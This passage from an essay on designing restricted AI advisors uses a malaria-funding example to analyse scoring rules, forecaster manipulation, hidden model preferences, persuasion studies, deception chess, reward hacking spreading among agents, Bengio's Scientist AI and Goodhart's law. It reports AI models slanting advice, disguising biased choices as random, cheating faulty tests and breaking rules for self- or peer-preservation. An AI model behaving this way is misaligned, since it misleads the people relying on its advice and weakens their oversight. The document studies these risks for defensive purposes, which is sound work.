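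Abram Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. According to Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Othman and Sandholm showed that if the decision maker chooses without randomness, no scoring rule can give a single forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Hudson describes a related result of theirs about symmetric rules, which score forecasts without treating some outcomes as better than others. With one forecaster, no symmetric rule can guarantee that a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast will get the option they would really prefer.

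A forecaster can also gain by steering people towards an option whose forecast it can correct. Suppose the company in Chen and colleagues' example of solar and wind power already has forecasts of a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind, and pays experts for improving on them. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

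### Trying every option some of the time

The AI gains from lying about programme A only because nobody tests the lie. Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty about all the options strictly best, whatever the final choice, if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker divides each score by the probability of the choice that led to it, so the rarer tests of unlikely options count for more.

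In the example, the agency could fund the programme with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If the AI is honest, its average loss is 0.24 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.33. If it says that A has a 5% chance, the agency will try A only once in a hundred times, but the loss from A will be multiplied by 100 when it does. A's average loss rises to about 0.54 and the total to about 0.63, so the AI no longer gains by lying.

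Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be chosen, and marks count for more on questions that are less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The drawback is that the agency must sometimes act against good advice. If it gives nets and spraying a 1% chance each, it will avert 20 fewer deaths on average than if it always funded the medicine. Reducing each chance to one in a thousand lowers that number to two, but the AI's score for a rejected option then depends on a test that happens once in a thousand decisions and is weighted a thousandfold. Hudson points out that training on such rare events takes an enormous amount of data.

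Randomising is also acceptable only if the agency could tolerate every option on the list. A person may promise to follow a lottery and then refuse when it picks something terrible. This risk is smaller if the agency has already vetted all three programmes, as it should before asking about them. Chen and colleagues note that the agency can set the exact probabilities after seeing the forecasts, provided that the forecasters believe every option will have a chance of being picked.

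### Paying for results

If a restricted advisor only names a programme, the agency can follow its advice and reward it in proportion to the utility that results, without using a forecasting score. With one point for a success, naming programme A earns 0.6 points on average and naming B earns 0.1, so the AI does best by naming the better programme. The agency doesn't need to know how the other programme would have turned out.

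Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as giving the expert shares in the project. They prove that, apart from some unusual cases, every payment scheme that never encourages a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares whose value rises with the asker's utility. If the agency also wants to know the expected utility, it can sell the shares at a gradually rising price. The AI will keep buying until the price equals what it expects a share to be worth, so the agency can read the AI's estimate from the price at which it stops.

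Chen and Kash give a payment rule that does the same thing in one step. For a programme that either succeeds or fails, the rule pays one point for success and deducts the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecast of p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The point for success more than offsets the larger average deduction for A, which is harder to predict.

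One full point is the smallest bonus that works for every pair of programmes. If success earned only half a point, an AI choosing between programmes with a 40% and a 5% chance of success would still do better by getting the agency to fund the second. Its average score would be about −0.02, compared with −0.04 for the first.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that owning shares makes the expert want to maximise the asker's utility. If an AI can only name one of three programmes, and its reward depends only on this question, it maximises its reward by naming the programme with the highest expected utility. Pursuing the utility function, which the restricted question was supposed to avoid, then leads to the same behaviour as answering truthfully.

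Rewarding the AI for results is no longer equivalent to rewarding it for a true answer if it can add a paragraph of reasons, or if its reward also counts later years, because it could then gain by misleading the agency into spending more on malaria. Rewarding results is therefore reasonably safe when answers are short and the reward is episodic, and becomes riskier as the agency relaxes either restriction.

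Hudson objects to rewarding the AI by utility because people often can't specify their utility function. This has little force here, since anyone who asks a restricted question has already written one down. Hudson also objects that an outcome might change what the asker wants or make the asker unable to report honestly. In the agency's case, the reward depends on recorded deaths. Suppose the nets programme takes staff away from the clinics that register deaths, so that 1,000 deaths go unrecorded. Nets would then appear to avert 3,500 deaths, and the AI would get a larger reward for naming them than for naming the medicine. The agency would need somebody outside the programmes to count the deaths.

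### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes a way to reward accuracy without giving the AI a stake in which option people choose. Two or more AIs forecast the results of every option, and each is rewarded with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero, so an AI can gain only by being more accurate than its rivals. It gains nothing if people choose a more predictable option, because its rivals' accuracy scores rise by the same amount as its own.

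When the AIs disagree, the decision maker in the main version of the scheme believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best. Suppose two AIs both understate programme A, giving it a 5% chance, so the agency funds B. Their scores are equal, so neither earns anything. If one of them switches to the true figure of 60%, the agency will fund A and that AI will beat its rival by about 0.30. If one AI instead claims that B has a 90% chance, the other can say 10% and win by 0.64 when the agency tries B.

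Hudson proves that if all the AIs know the true probabilities, the decision maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and all the AIs are honest about that option. An equilibrium is a situation where no AI can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The AIs have no reason to lie about the other options, but no strict reason to be honest about them either. The same incentives hold when a series of questions repeatedly halves a long list, so people can search a thousand options in about ten comparisons.

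Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum. Developers shouldn't expect that training a forecaster for accuracy in the usual way will happen to make it honest about decisions.

The incentive to report honestly depends on all the AIs knowing the true probabilities. Suppose both AIs know that A has a 60% chance, but the first knows that B has a 50% chance while the second believes it is 10%. If both report honestly, the agency funds A and their scores are equal. But if the first AI claims that B has a 61% chance, the agency funds B, and the first AI beats the second by about 0.15 on average because its forecast for B is closer to the truth. It gains by steering the agency towards the subject its rival knows least about. Chen and Kash describe the same manipulation in markets where each forecaster earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast.

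This fits a less hopeful result from Oesterheld and Conitzer, who study experts with private information. They find that when any one expert might know something that would overturn the others' advice, a scheme that elicits truthful advice must still reward each expert like a shareholder in the project, so no expert may profit from its failure. In Hudson's scheme, an AI can profit from a failure by predicting it better than its rivals.

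Hudson thinks differences in information matter less if both forecasts come from the same model. He tested this in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without a safeguard, the models became accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate overall, and the simulated user's utility stopped improving. Accuracy and utility both kept rising under zero-sum scoring. In a second experiment, zero-sum scoring also removed manipulative habits that models had already learned, and it worked best when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

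Two copies of one model will mostly share knowledge, which helps prevent this kind of manipulation, but they will also share mistakes. If both wrongly predict that families won't use bed nets, competition won't give either copy an incentive to change its answer.

Rewarding a restricted advisor for results seems better than using competing forecasters, as long as the answer stays short. It needs only one AI, doesn't require anyone to know the true probabilities, and uses a utility function that the agency has to write anyway. Competing forecasters would make more sense if the agency wanted full forecasts to help it notice effects it had left out of the function.

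### Rewarding "I don't know"

If an AI must name the best programme and earns a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it should guess "medicine" at 34% confidence when the other two are at 33%, even though it has almost no idea which is best. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make things up partly because most tests give no more credit for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer.

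One proposal is to penalise mistakes and tell the model how large the penalty is. If a right answer scores one point, a blank scores zero and a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the AI's expected score only when it is more than 75% confident. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points sets the confidence threshold at t. The agency could train its advisor this way on questions with known answers, such as the results of trials that compared several programmes directly.

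This is the wrong threshold for a real decision. An advisor that is only 40% sure nets are best may still be right to recommend them if they have the highest expected utility and the agency has to fund something. Admitting ignorance is valuable when the agency can do something about it.

Suppose the medicine will avert either 3,000 deaths or 1,000, depending on whether the local parasites resist it, and the AI considers these equally likely. Nets will avert 2,200. The medicine averts 2,000 on average, so the advisor should name nets. But if a short trial could show whether the parasites resist the medicine, the agency would avert 3,000 deaths half the time and 2,200 the other half, an average of 2,600. Even if the delay led to 200 deaths, the trial would be better than choosing nets immediately.

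The agency can get this benefit by listing "run a trial, then fund whichever programme looks better" as a fourth option. An advisor rewarded for results will name it when the information is worth the delay, and the agency doesn't have to decide how many points an "I don't know" should earn. A blank answer is still useful when the question is faulty, for example if the manufacturer has stopped making the medicine. The agency could then keep its current programme and reward the AI according to how that programme does, so the AI would gain nothing by leaving the answer blank when it knew of something better.

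## An advisor with goals of its own

The case for rewarding a restricted advisor based on its results assumed that training works perfectly. Real training might produce an AI that pursues something other than its reward, even if the reward is exactly right.

Training only makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more common. It doesn't install the reward as the AI's goal, so any goal that leads to such answers can survive. Suppose the health agency trains its advisor on a few hundred past decisions, and the programme that saved the most lives nearly always happened to be the one that relied most on software. An AI that names the programme with the highest utility and an AI that names the programme with the most work for software would give nearly the same answers and earn nearly the same reward. The agency might not notice which one it had until it asked about a region where volunteers handing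 out nets would do better than a programme that relied on software.

An AI could earn a perfect score while pursuing a goal unrelated to malaria. If it wanted to stay in use, for example, it would have good reason to answer truthfully in training, since developers replace advisors that do badly. After training, it would tell the truth only as long as doing so helped it stay in use.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unintended goals to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that evaluators like, so training favours answers for their effect on the reader. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the first stage could explain "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other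 AIs, although doing so doesn't seem to serve any goal a user gave it.

Some learned preferences already affect advice. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

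Betley and colleagues think this may be hard to train away, because such questions have no single known answer and one reply can't reveal a bias. Rewarding the advisor for results gives a better training signal, since the agency eventually counts the deaths. But a bias that caused 50 deaths out of 3,000 would be hidden by the ordinary variation between rainy seasons, so training would barely discourage it.

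### What it could do with restricted answers

The simplest thing a badly motivated advisor could do is name a worse programme. The list of options limits the damage. With the figures used so far, the agency would lose at most 1,500 averted deaths by funding spraying instead of the medicine. The agency also accepted some risk of a hidden disaster when it wrote the three options, and even a hostile AI can at most triple that risk. However, the agency probably wouldn't discover the lie, because it never sees what the other two programmes would have done.

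An advisor that favours its own aims only when doing so barely lowers the score would be even harder to catch. A tie-breaking rule stops it from choosing between programmes with exactly equal scores, but the agency can't do much about near ties, because an AI that only names a programme doesn't reveal how close the scores were.

Small preferences add up over many questions. Suppose the advisor favours whichever option gives software a bigger role, as long as no more than 20 extra lives are lost. After 50 questions, the agency could have lost 1,000 lives and handed much of its health system to software without any single answer looking odd. The advisor doesn't need a plan or a memory to do this. Episodic reward removes the incentive to set up later answers, but a constant preference still pushes every answer in the same direction.

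The agency can guard against a drift it anticipates, for example by capping the role software may play. It should also avoid asking the advisor about its own rules. "Which of these three ways of consulting you would avert the most deaths?" is a properly restricted question, but it invites an AI with its own aims to choose the option that gives it more influence.

### Slanted recommendations

An experiment with flight bookings comes close to testing how much a stated goal helps against a competing preference. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told models acting as travel assistants that certain airlines sponsored the site. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored one at $500 to $700. On average, ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time.

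When the user added a rule to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, the rate fell to 2.4%. Asking first for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered it to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, the rate started at 53%, fell to 6.5% with the rule, and reached zero with the table.

Those two short sentences had a striking effect, and the version with the rule is nearly a restricted question. But the models could see the prices, so the rule almost completely determined the answer, and anyone could check that answer. The preference for sponsors also came from an instruction, which another instruction may override more easily than a preference learned in training.

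In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied learned preferences by testing six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. In separate conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way. All six models could argue for either side at almost full strength. But when users wanted help thinking a question through, the models criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies if it conflicted with their own, and in 16% if it agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view.

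So models can set a preference aside when they are told what to aim for, and a utility function specifies that. But the preference is still there. On public policy, the model Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier reading its internal activity identified the side Ministral itself had chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When Pradhan and colleagues pushed that activity the other way, the advice reversed in two of the three models they could examine this way.

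A preference could therefore return wherever the stated goal leaves room for judgement, and forecasts require a lot of it. In another of the experiments by Betley and colleagues, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then 48 million, then 41 million, and settled on 36 million, writing throughout that it was ignoring the bet.

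That is a drop of one third. If an advisor marked down the medicine by the same fraction, its forecast would fall from 3,000 deaths averted to 2,000, below the 2,500 for nets, and it would name nets even though the agency's utility function was clear. Giraffe spots are much easier to fudge than the results of good medical trials, and many of the biases that Betley and colleagues found are small. Still, a restricted question fixes what counts as a good outcome but leaves the AI to estimate how likely each outcome is, and a preference would affect the answer through those estimates.

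An advisor can act on its own preferences even when it only picks between options. Betley and colleagues asked models to break a user's tie between two leisure activities by choosing at random. OpenAI's and Google's models, and some of Anthropic's, tended to choose the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the choice as random. The agency should therefore use a real lottery to break ties instead of asking the advisor to choose.

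Restricted answers are at least easy to compare. The agency can ask the same question many times in new conversations, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the programmes or the name of the company that makes the nets. If the advisor chooses "nets" 80% of the time under one company name and 40% under another, something other than malaria is affecting the answer. Betley and colleagues measured bias in much this way. The test can only find preferences that somebody thinks to look for, but the agency can remove many irrelevant details from the question.

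### What removing the prose achieves

A general advisor usually explains itself, and an AI with its own aims could use the explanation to change what people believe or want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

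| Persuader | Average words per message | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | about 14 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | about 10 |
| Debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 59 | about 10 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | about 8 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with a conversation about something else.

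The effect on opinions faded from about 13 points to 2 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The fading matters less if the asker decides the same afternoon.

In a second study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This had a small but statistically significant effect on opinion, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation had an effect equivalent to 21 points.

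The difference probably depends on how often and how directly the chatbot could argue for its position. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. But users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it few, and were no more persuaded, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

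An agency asking for advice on malaria differs from those users because it raises the subject every time and wants to hear about it at length, so a shopping experiment is probably a better guide. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked one ebook in five as sponsored and let people choose one to keep. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, against 22.4% with an ordinary search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%, but only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias.

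These results suggest that most of an AI's influence on someone who is still undecided comes from the prose it writes. An AI that can say only "nets", "spraying" or "medicine" has almost no way to persuade. Shortening its messages isn't enough to prevent persuasion, because an AI limited to about 50 words a message was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

But the AI may not need to persuade anybody. If the agency has decided to fund whatever the AI names, the one-word answer "spraying" gets spraying funded just as surely as ten pages of argument would. Limiting the AI to short answers mainly protects everything else the agency controls, such as its scores, its next list of options and its willingness to keep checking answers.

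The agency also gives up reasons that might have exposed a bad recommendation. Readers wouldn't reliably spot false claims in those reasons, going by Hackenburg and colleagues' results. An agency that wants the reasons could give them to fact-checkers who have no say in the decision and report only which claims were wrong.

### Chess advice from a possible enemy

Miller and colleagues proposed a chess experiment to study advice from a much stronger player who may want the listener to lose. It has four AI players: an advisee, an opponent, a friendly oracle and a hostile one. The oracles play much better than the advisee because they have more computing power. All four learn by playing an enormous number of games, as DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did. The advisee gets one of the oracles at random and knows only the odds of getting each one. The oracle's messages could be a single move,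 several moves or moves with reasons, so the experiment could also measure what written reasons add to the advice.

Miller and colleagues particularly want to know how confident the advisee must be that the oracle is friendly before listening to it at all. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%.

The health agency can similarly work out how likely the advisor must be to be friendly for its advice to be worth following. Suppose that without an advisor the agency would fund nets, which avert 2,500 deaths. A friendly advisor names the medicine, which averts 3,000, and a hostile one names spraying, which averts 1,500. If the advisor is friendly with probability q, following it averts 1,500 + 1,500q deaths on average, which is better than 2,500 only if q is above two thirds. If the agency replaces spraying with a programme that averts 2,400, following the advice averts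 2,400 + 600q on average, which is better than 2,500 if q is above one sixth. Improving the worst option on the list can therefore do as much good as finding a more trustworthy advisor.

Miller and colleagues expect a hostile oracle to give good advice most of the time, since an obviously bad move would expose it. A friendly oracle may have to recommend moves that look good as well as being good, because the best move sometimes looks strange to a weaker player. This should only be a problem if the agency overrules answers it finds suspicious instead of following every one.

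They left others to run the experiment. People on LessWrong tried a version with human advisors, and *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported the first game. The player, Alex, faced a chess program with the help of three advisors, all much stronger players than Alex. One advisor was honest, and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some of the advisors were lying but not which ones, and everyone discussed the moves for about two and a half hours.

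Alex won, but put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest advisor. According to *Deception Chess*, this liar had given almost entirely good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. At one point the liar made up a warning that a queen move recommended by the honest advisor might get Alex's queen trapped. Analysis after the game showed that the warning was correct. Alex found it much easier to judge suggested moves than to think of good ones, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to check an advisor's answers.

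The second game had the opposite result. Max, who was new to chess, had one honest advisor and two liars, and the gap in skill between player and advisors was wider than in the first game. With time running short, a liar told Max to capture a rook. The honest advisor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook anyway, lost the queen on the next move and was soon checkmated. Max had trouble with chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars.

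Two games with different players, opponents and skill gaps can't establish much, and Zane never organised a third. The games also tested open discussion, which is closer to a general advisor than to a restricted one. A lying chess advisor may recommend any legal move, and most are bad, while a restricted advisor can only name programmes that the agency has already vetted. But the liar's patience in the first game is a good reason to doubt that a long record of sound answers proves an advisor's good intentions.

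### Asking more than one advisor

The agency could put the same restricted question to several AIs and act only if they agree. If two separately trained advisors each have a 10% chance of secretly favouring spraying, and these chances are independent, the chance that both do is only 1%. If the advisors are two copies of one model, the chance is still 10%, so consulting the second adds no protection.

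Advisors from different companies will probably share fewer preferences. Pradhan and colleagues found that models from different developers take different sides on contested questions. But developers train on much of the same human writing, so their advisors' advice could all reflect the same drive or mistake. Advisors may also favour models from their own developer when they judge one another. Betley and colleagues had AI coding assistants grade answers that all came from the same model but carried different labels. Anthropic's assistant gave higher marks to answers labelled with an older Claude model's name than to those labelled with an OpenAI model's name, and OpenAI's assistant did the reverse on one of two sets of answers.

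Separately trained advisors can still influence each other if they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only a forbidden trick could pass. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

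Vaid's experiments didn't compare agents that share a training history with agents that don't, so they don't show how much protection a mixed group of advisors gives. They do suggest that the agency should keep each advisor's answers from the others and start a new conversation for each question. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

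Restricted answers make independent advisors easy to use, because the agency can see at once whether two names match. Mismatches give the agency a short list of questions to examine more closely. A mismatch doesn't prove that either advisor is lying, since honest forecasters can disagree, and if one is lying, it doesn't show which.

### An advisor without goals

These precautions would matter less if the advisor had no goals. Byrnes has suggested a "non-consequentialist" oracle, which would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and then give its best guess, without predicting the effects of that answer. He argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting the effect of one's words. He considers it an open question how to build one.

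A restricted question suits this design well because the AI has to predict the effects of the medicine but not the effects of answering "medicine". The design would prevent self-fulfilling answers and attempts to influence the agency's next list. It might not prevent the kind of bias that Betley and colleagues measured, because a model could habitually favour an answer without considering the consequences.

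The Scientist AI, developed by Yoshua Bengio and others, takes a different approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system that forms theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would have no lasting goals. In the later version from Bengio's organisation LawZero, the central part is a "Predictor", which is allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers but should have no stake in them. Bengio and colleagues describe four main steps:

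1. Software relabels the training text so that claims don't pass for facts. If an insecticide company writes that spraying is harmless, the Predictor learns that the company said so on a certain date, which is something to explain and not necessarily to believe.
2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the data and a set of starting assumptions.
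3. Its training depends only on those assumptions and a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after people use its answers can affect its score. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training.
4. Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks the Predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of specified harms, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

The first step is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating human drives, and the third to stop it from learning to steer events. As *AI Safety* explains, the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training score. This rules out rewarding an advisor according to results, which looked like the best method when the only concern was giving the AI a reason to tell the truth. Such rewards select AIs for their effects on the world, which is how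 Bengio and colleagues think unwanted goals arise.

The health agency could build a restricted advisor out of such a Predictor without telling it the utility function. An ordinary program would query the Predictor for the probabilities of different death tolls under each programme, calculate each programme's expected utility and print the name of the best one. The Predictor wouldn't need to know what the agency wanted, so it would have a harder time favouring or opposing that aim.

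Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a catastrophe past the safety check, a Predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many related questions. Training never rewards this pattern, so it would have to arise by accident. If a Predictor had an even chance of understating the harm on each of 20 unrelated questions, it would do so on all of them about once in a million times.

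Real errors aren't so independent. A single false belief about how mosquitoes develop resistance could distort all 20 answers. To deal with this, the proof relies heavily on the assumption that training doesn't happen to concentrate on the rare dangerous patterns. The design also has an important gap, because Bengio and colleagues state what the relabelling software must achieve but don't provide a finished method for achieving it.

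The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors. One wrong number could be enough to rank spraying above the medicine. A short list of vetted options limits the damage from a single wrong answer, so the two approaches complement each other fairly well.

The obvious objection is Yudkowsky's argument that finding good answers already requires goal-directed search. The Scientist AI does search. One component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. But a search for the best explanation of fixed data doesn't have to consider how the answer will affect anyone, and Yudkowsky worried most about search that could act on the world.

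The objection is harder to answer when the data run out. Scientists learn much by choosing experiments, and choosing them well requires planning. Bengio and colleagues would leave planning to separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking its proposals for harm, but the whole system would then contain an agent again. An agency could instead have its own scientists propose three possible trials and ask which would reveal most about drug resistance. This is another restricted question, and people still do the planning, though they will sometimes miss the best trial.

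## When the stated utility function is wrong

Even an advisor with perfect forecasts and no goals of its own would answer only the question the agency wrote. If the utility function leaves out something important, the correct answer to that question can be the worst option on the list.

The health agency's function counts deaths averted over five years. Suppose the agency has decided to spray a large new region and asks how many rounds of spraying to pay for. Each round kills the mosquitoes that the insecticide still works on, and the resistant ones survive and breed. After year five the insecticide becomes less and less effective, and the function does not count the resulting deaths.

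| Rounds of spraying in five years | Deaths averted in five years | Later deaths from resistance | Deaths averted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,080 | 120 | 960 |
| 4 | 1,920 | 480 | 1,440 |
| 6 | 2,520 | 1,080 | 1,440 |
| 8 | 2,880 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

On any list taken from this table, the advisor correctly names the option with the most spraying. If the list stops at four rounds, that is also the best option overall. If it goes up to ten, the advisor names the one plan that saves nobody in the long run. The function matches the agency's real aim for light spraying, so years of good results from cautious lists wouldn't reveal the flaw.

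### Longer lists

A longer list can do similar damage even if the agency never means to try anything extreme. In the earlier example, the drafts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2,000 deaths averted and a standard deviation of 500. Suppose the average programme also causes 500 deaths after year five, and that 64% of any improvement in the score is real while the other 36% is offset by extra later deaths.

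In the last column of the next table, one programme in a hundred uses a new chemical that averts 5,000 deaths within five years but causes 10,000 afterwards.

| Programmes on the list | Winner's score without the trap | Deaths averted overall without the trap | Deaths averted overall with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 2,420 | 1,770 | 1,570 |
| 21 | 2,940 | 2,100 | 750 |
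| 201 | 3,370 | 2,380 | −4,020 |

Without the trap, longer lists keep helping, although the flaw in the function does more harm as they grow. With the right function, the advisor would find a programme averting about 1,840 deaths on a list of three and about 2,600 on a list of 201. The flaw reduces these figures by about 70 and 220. With the trap, the agency does best with a list of about three. A list of 201 has an 87% chance of including the new chemical, and the advisor always names it when it is listed.

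When the function itself rewards a disaster, a truthful advisor finds it as reliably as a hostile one would.

### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), it began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

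- Regressional: the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing by the measure partly selects for the mismatch. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall players who can't play.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary options breaks down for unusual ones, as it does for ten rounds of spraying.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Closing the clinics that register deaths would lower the recorded death toll and save nobody.
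- Adversarial: somebody games the measure for their own ends. A manufacturer who knew the agency's function could sell it nets that fall apart in year six.

The optimiser's curse has a similar symptom but a different cause. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. The best of three drafts also beat the average draft by 0.85 standard deviations, but that gain was real because the drafts differed in actual value. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this still held after Smith and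 Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

The optimizer's curse comes from errors in the estimates, whereas Goodhart's law comes from optimizing the wrong measure. An advisor that forecasts five-year deaths perfectly avoids the curse on that measure, but it will still name the ten-round plan. The curse can also be fairly harmless. In Smith and Winkler's example, the decision-maker is disappointed but has lost nothing, because no other option was better. An agency that picks ten rounds, however, would have done better by choosing from the table at random.

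The two overlap if the agency treats its own function as a rough estimate of what it really wants. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment is then useful. It starts from the value of a typical option and moves towards the estimate only as far as the estimate is reliable. Suppose a typical programme scores 2,000, nets score 2,500 and an unfamiliar chemical scores 2,900. If the agency moves 90% of the way from 2,000 to the estimate for nets, but only 40% of the way for the less reliable chemical estimate, the adjusted scores are 2,450 and 2,360, so it should choose nets.

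If the advisor only names an option, the agency has no scores to adjust, so the discount has to be built into the utility function. Someone also has to know which scores to trust less. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

### Best-of-n selection

Developers of language models use a very similar procedure called "best-of-n". A model writes n answers to the same request, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The second model, called a reward model, usually learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The n answers correspond to the agency's options and the reward model to its utility function. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the reward model ranks every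 answer correctly, no other reward model can make best-of-n choose better answers. Researchers have also studied in some detail what happens when the ranking is wrong.

They measure how hard best-of-n selects by its divergence from simply taking the first answer, which for n answers is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each answer a rank u, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the best of n. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

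The divergence is 0.43 nats for three options and 4.31 nats for 201. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound, which many earlier papers had mistakenly treated as exact. It is nearly exact only if the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n. If a model can give only two answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Similarly, if an agency's staff keep drafting the same two plans, a longer list hardly changes what the agency does. The formula also assumes that the options come independently from one source, so it doesn't cover an adaptive series, where each answer influences the next drafts.

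### Measuring over-optimisation

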